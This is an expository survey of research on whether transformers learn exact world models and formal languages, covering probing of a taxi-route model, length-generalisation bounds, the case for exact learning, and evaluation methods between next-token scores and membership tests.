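The taxi results turned out to have a more complicated explanation. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map in the activations of the model trained on random walks. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations at least 90% of the time. The model also uses this information to choose moves. When they edited the activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection next to its destination, the model chose the right move from the new position in 93% of cases, compared with 8% after random edits.

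They traced the model's mistakes to overlap between its representations of different intersections. When the signal for the current position is weak, the model can act as if it were at another intersection and output an illegal move. This happens mostly in unfamiliar situations, such as when the taxi has made at least 60 moves but is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations make up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of a test with distant destinations. In that test, 8.5% of the routes contained an illegal move.

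A model can score low on the compression test because it makes mistakes later in the route, even if it correctly represents the intersection that both prefixes lead to. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of prefixes that lead to the same state, including 94 pairs that failed the test. For every pair, the activations after both prefixes indicated the correct intersection. When they lengthened the continuations by moving the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the model still represented its location correctly after the prefixes.

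The original conclusion still holds for the other two models, in which Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% and 17% of intersections that reliably. The random-walk model represents the map but doesn't always follow it. It therefore still fails to generate the right language, but this doesn't show that its map is wrong.

### Strings longer than the training data

A model that handles every state correctly on short strings may still fail on longer ones. RegBench's strings have at most 50 symbols in both training and testing, so even a perfect score doesn't show how a model would do on strings of 500.

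For DFAs, we can calculate how long the examples need to be. If two ten-state DFAs recognise different languages, they disagree on some string of at most 18 symbols. To prove this, we pool their 20 states and divide them into accepting and rejecting groups. In each round, we split any group in which the same symbol takes different states to different groups, which separates states that differ only on strings one symbol longer than before. We stop when a round splits nothing. Splitting starts from two groups and can produce at most 20, so at most 18 rounds can split a group. If the two start states are still in the same group at the end, the languages are identical. A learner that knows the target has at most ten states can therefore identify it from the labels of all strings of up to 18 symbols.

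Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, asked whether a similar calculation is possible for transformers. They used C-RASP, a small programming language for counting symbols and comparing the counts. It can define exactly the same languages as transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. Huang and colleagues had shown in 2025 that an idealised learner can generalise to all lengths on these languages, but only in Gold's sense, with no way to tell what training length is enough. Chen and colleagues then asked for a training length that a program can calculate from a limit on the target's complexity. If the learner knows that limit, this requirement is equivalent to Gold's stricter criterion, under which the learner must announce when it has identified the language.

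Yang and colleagues proved that no program can calculate such a length, even for transformers with two layers:

1. If we could calculate a sufficient length, we could check whether two C-RASP programs define the same language by comparing them on every string up to that length.
2. We could therefore also check whether a program accepts any string at all, by comparing it with one that accepts nothing.
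3. But Yang and colleagues can turn any polynomial equation into a C-RASP program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. The strings represent numbers by how often each symbol occurs. For example, xxzzyZZYzzyZZYzzyZZY has two x's, three y's and six z's, which represents 2 × 3 = 6.
4. No program can decide whether every such equation has a solution, as mathematicians proved in answer to Hilbert's tenth problem. So no program can calculate the length.

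If the transformer also rounds its numbers inside attention, we can calculate a sufficient length, but that length may grow exponentially with the transformer's size. One such transformer, with 20 bits of precision, accepts only strings with at least 2²⁰ a's, so on strings of fewer than a million symbols it gives the same answers as a transformer that rejects everything.

These theorems require perfect agreement on every string and apply to the hardest targets, so they don't show that ordinary tasks need such long examples. In practice, models usually generalise only partly to longer strings. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols worked on strings of 150, and others trained on up to 40 worked on strings of 500, but performance declined on longer strings. In a 2021 experiment on addition, models of every size tested failed to add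 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones, while models trained on 30-digit numbers generalised to 60-digit ones. Beyond a certain point, more examples made little difference.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) helps to explain why longer examples can matter more than additional ones. One of its test languages contains the strings that use every letter of an alphabet at least once. If the alphabet has 15 letters, no string of fewer than 15 symbols can belong to the language. A random string of 15 symbols uses all the letters only about three times in a million, but a random string of 60 symbols does so 78% of the time. A learner would therefore need a vast number of short strings to see what a few long ones show. In the paper's experiments, transformers were tested on strings five times as long as their training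 strings. They often did better when trained on fewer, longer strings than on many short ones with the same total number of symbols.

Their theorem covers transformers that round all their numbers and have no information about position. Such a transformer works like an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. If the training strings are long enough that most of them reach a state the automaton cannot leave, the learner will rarely learn anything new from longer strings. With enough of these examples, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the learner's error is below 3ε on random strings of any greater length. This is closer to PAC learning than to Gold's criterion, because the learner may still be wrong on rare strings. The constants in the theorem are too large to give realistic sample sizes.

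### The case for exact learning

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Statistical Learning* that for tasks such as arithmetic and logical deduction, a learner should aim to be right on every input, not just on average. This is the same as being right under every distribution of inputs, whereas PAC learning tests the learner on the same distribution its examples came from.

Their main example uses two rules for comparing a pair of numbers. One accepts the pair if the left number is greater than or equal to the right one, and the other accepts it only if the left number is strictly greater. The rules give different answers only when the numbers are equal, which happens about once in 4.3 billion random pairs of 32-bit numbers. A learner with fewer than half that many random examples has less than an even chance of seeing an equal pair. If it sees none, its examples are the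 same under both rules, so it gives the same answer in both cases and must be wrong in one of them. For at least one of the rules, it therefore fails to identify the correct rule at least a quarter of the time. Both rules are very simple, and a learner that picks the wrong one still gets an almost perfect average score.

Many learners have no built-in preference for the right rule, although a learner could be designed to have one. If we swap the two numbers in every example and reverse the labels, "greater than or equal" becomes "strictly greater". An ordinary feed-forward network that starts from suitably random weights treats these two versions of the problem alike, so without an equal pair in the training examples, nothing favours the correct rule. György and colleagues also point out that next-token training can make an exact solution worse. In an experiment they cite, a transformer started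 with weights that solved a logical problem perfectly, and training it on examples of that problem destroyed the solution.

György and colleagues support their case with simple mistakes that advanced language models made in studies from 2023 to 2025. They acknowledge that newer models often avoid these mistakes, so the examples are weak evidence about current models. The mathematical argument doesn't depend on the examples.

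A stronger objection is that exact learning may be unattainable. György and colleagues' own theorem rules it out for any learner that gets too few random examples, and checking success can be just as hard. To confirm that a network compares 32-bit numbers correctly, we might have to test all 2⁶⁴ pairs. They respond that researchers should change how they train models. For the comparison rule, a teacher who knows the answer needs to choose at most 130 examples for a standard learner, the maximum-margin classifier, to find the rule exactly. They also trained a transformer to write out each step of simple logical deductions. It solved every test problem from the same source as its training data and 99.9% of those from another source, which is a large improvement but still not exact learning.

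Choosing examples works when somebody already knows the rule, as in arithmetic. It is less useful for an unknown language, and much of ordinary language has no exact rule to find. Speakers disagree about which sentences are acceptable, and some sentences are odd but not clearly unacceptable. György and colleagues limit their proposal to questions with well-defined correct answers, so these difficulties limit where it applies but don't refute it.

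Even for deduction, the learned part of a system doesn't always have to be exact. In AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems, a formal checker rejects incorrect proofs, so the neural network's mistakes waste time but don't produce false results. György and colleagues accept this for problems already stated in a formal language. If a problem is in English, a learned system has to translate it first, and the formal checker can't check whether the translation is faithful.

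Exact learning is also a poor way to compare imperfect models, because a model that makes one mistake in a million fails just like one that guesses. Prediction error can rank them. On RegBench, it helped Akyürek and colleagues find a mechanism that other networks lacked and that also improved those networks' predictions of real text. But a ranking is only useful if the test separates the models. In the taxi experiment, all three models scored almost perfectly on legal next moves, although they differed greatly in how well they handled detours.

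### Tests between the two extremes

A stricter next-token test, used by Bhattamishra and colleagues, counts a string as correct only if the model identifies all the legal next symbols, and no others, at every prefix. The model that ignores the first symbol of the four-symbol language would score zero, because it allows an illegal next symbol somewhere in every string. But the test still uses only prefixes of strings in the sample, so it can miss mistakes on rare or very long strings.

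Researchers can look for those mistakes directly with membership tests. They choose strings, have the model classify each one as inside or outside the language, and compare the results with the true labels. The strings can include very long ones and pairs that differ in only one symbol but have different labels. When the true automaton is small, researchers can also run the query-learning algorithm L* with the network as the teacher, then compare the resulting automaton with the true one.

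Large language models can also describe a system in writing, which lets researchers inspect the states in the description. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) does this with recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models describe the states, actions and transitions of games and social situations, and the researchers compare each description with a reference for up to three transitions from the start. This limit keeps the comparison manageable but can hide later differences. In the four-symbol language, for example, a description that ignored the first symbol would look correct for three transitions and be wrong at the fourth.

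How much these tests add depends on the language. On the line with five positions, three states have the same legal next moves. RegBench, by contrast, gives each state its own random set of legal symbols. In a typical automaton with eight states and eleven symbols, two given states have the same set less than 1% of the time, and only about one such automaton in five has any two states that share a set. For most RegBench languages, a model that gets every next-token distribution right has therefore also distinguished the states, at least on strings of up to 50 symbols.
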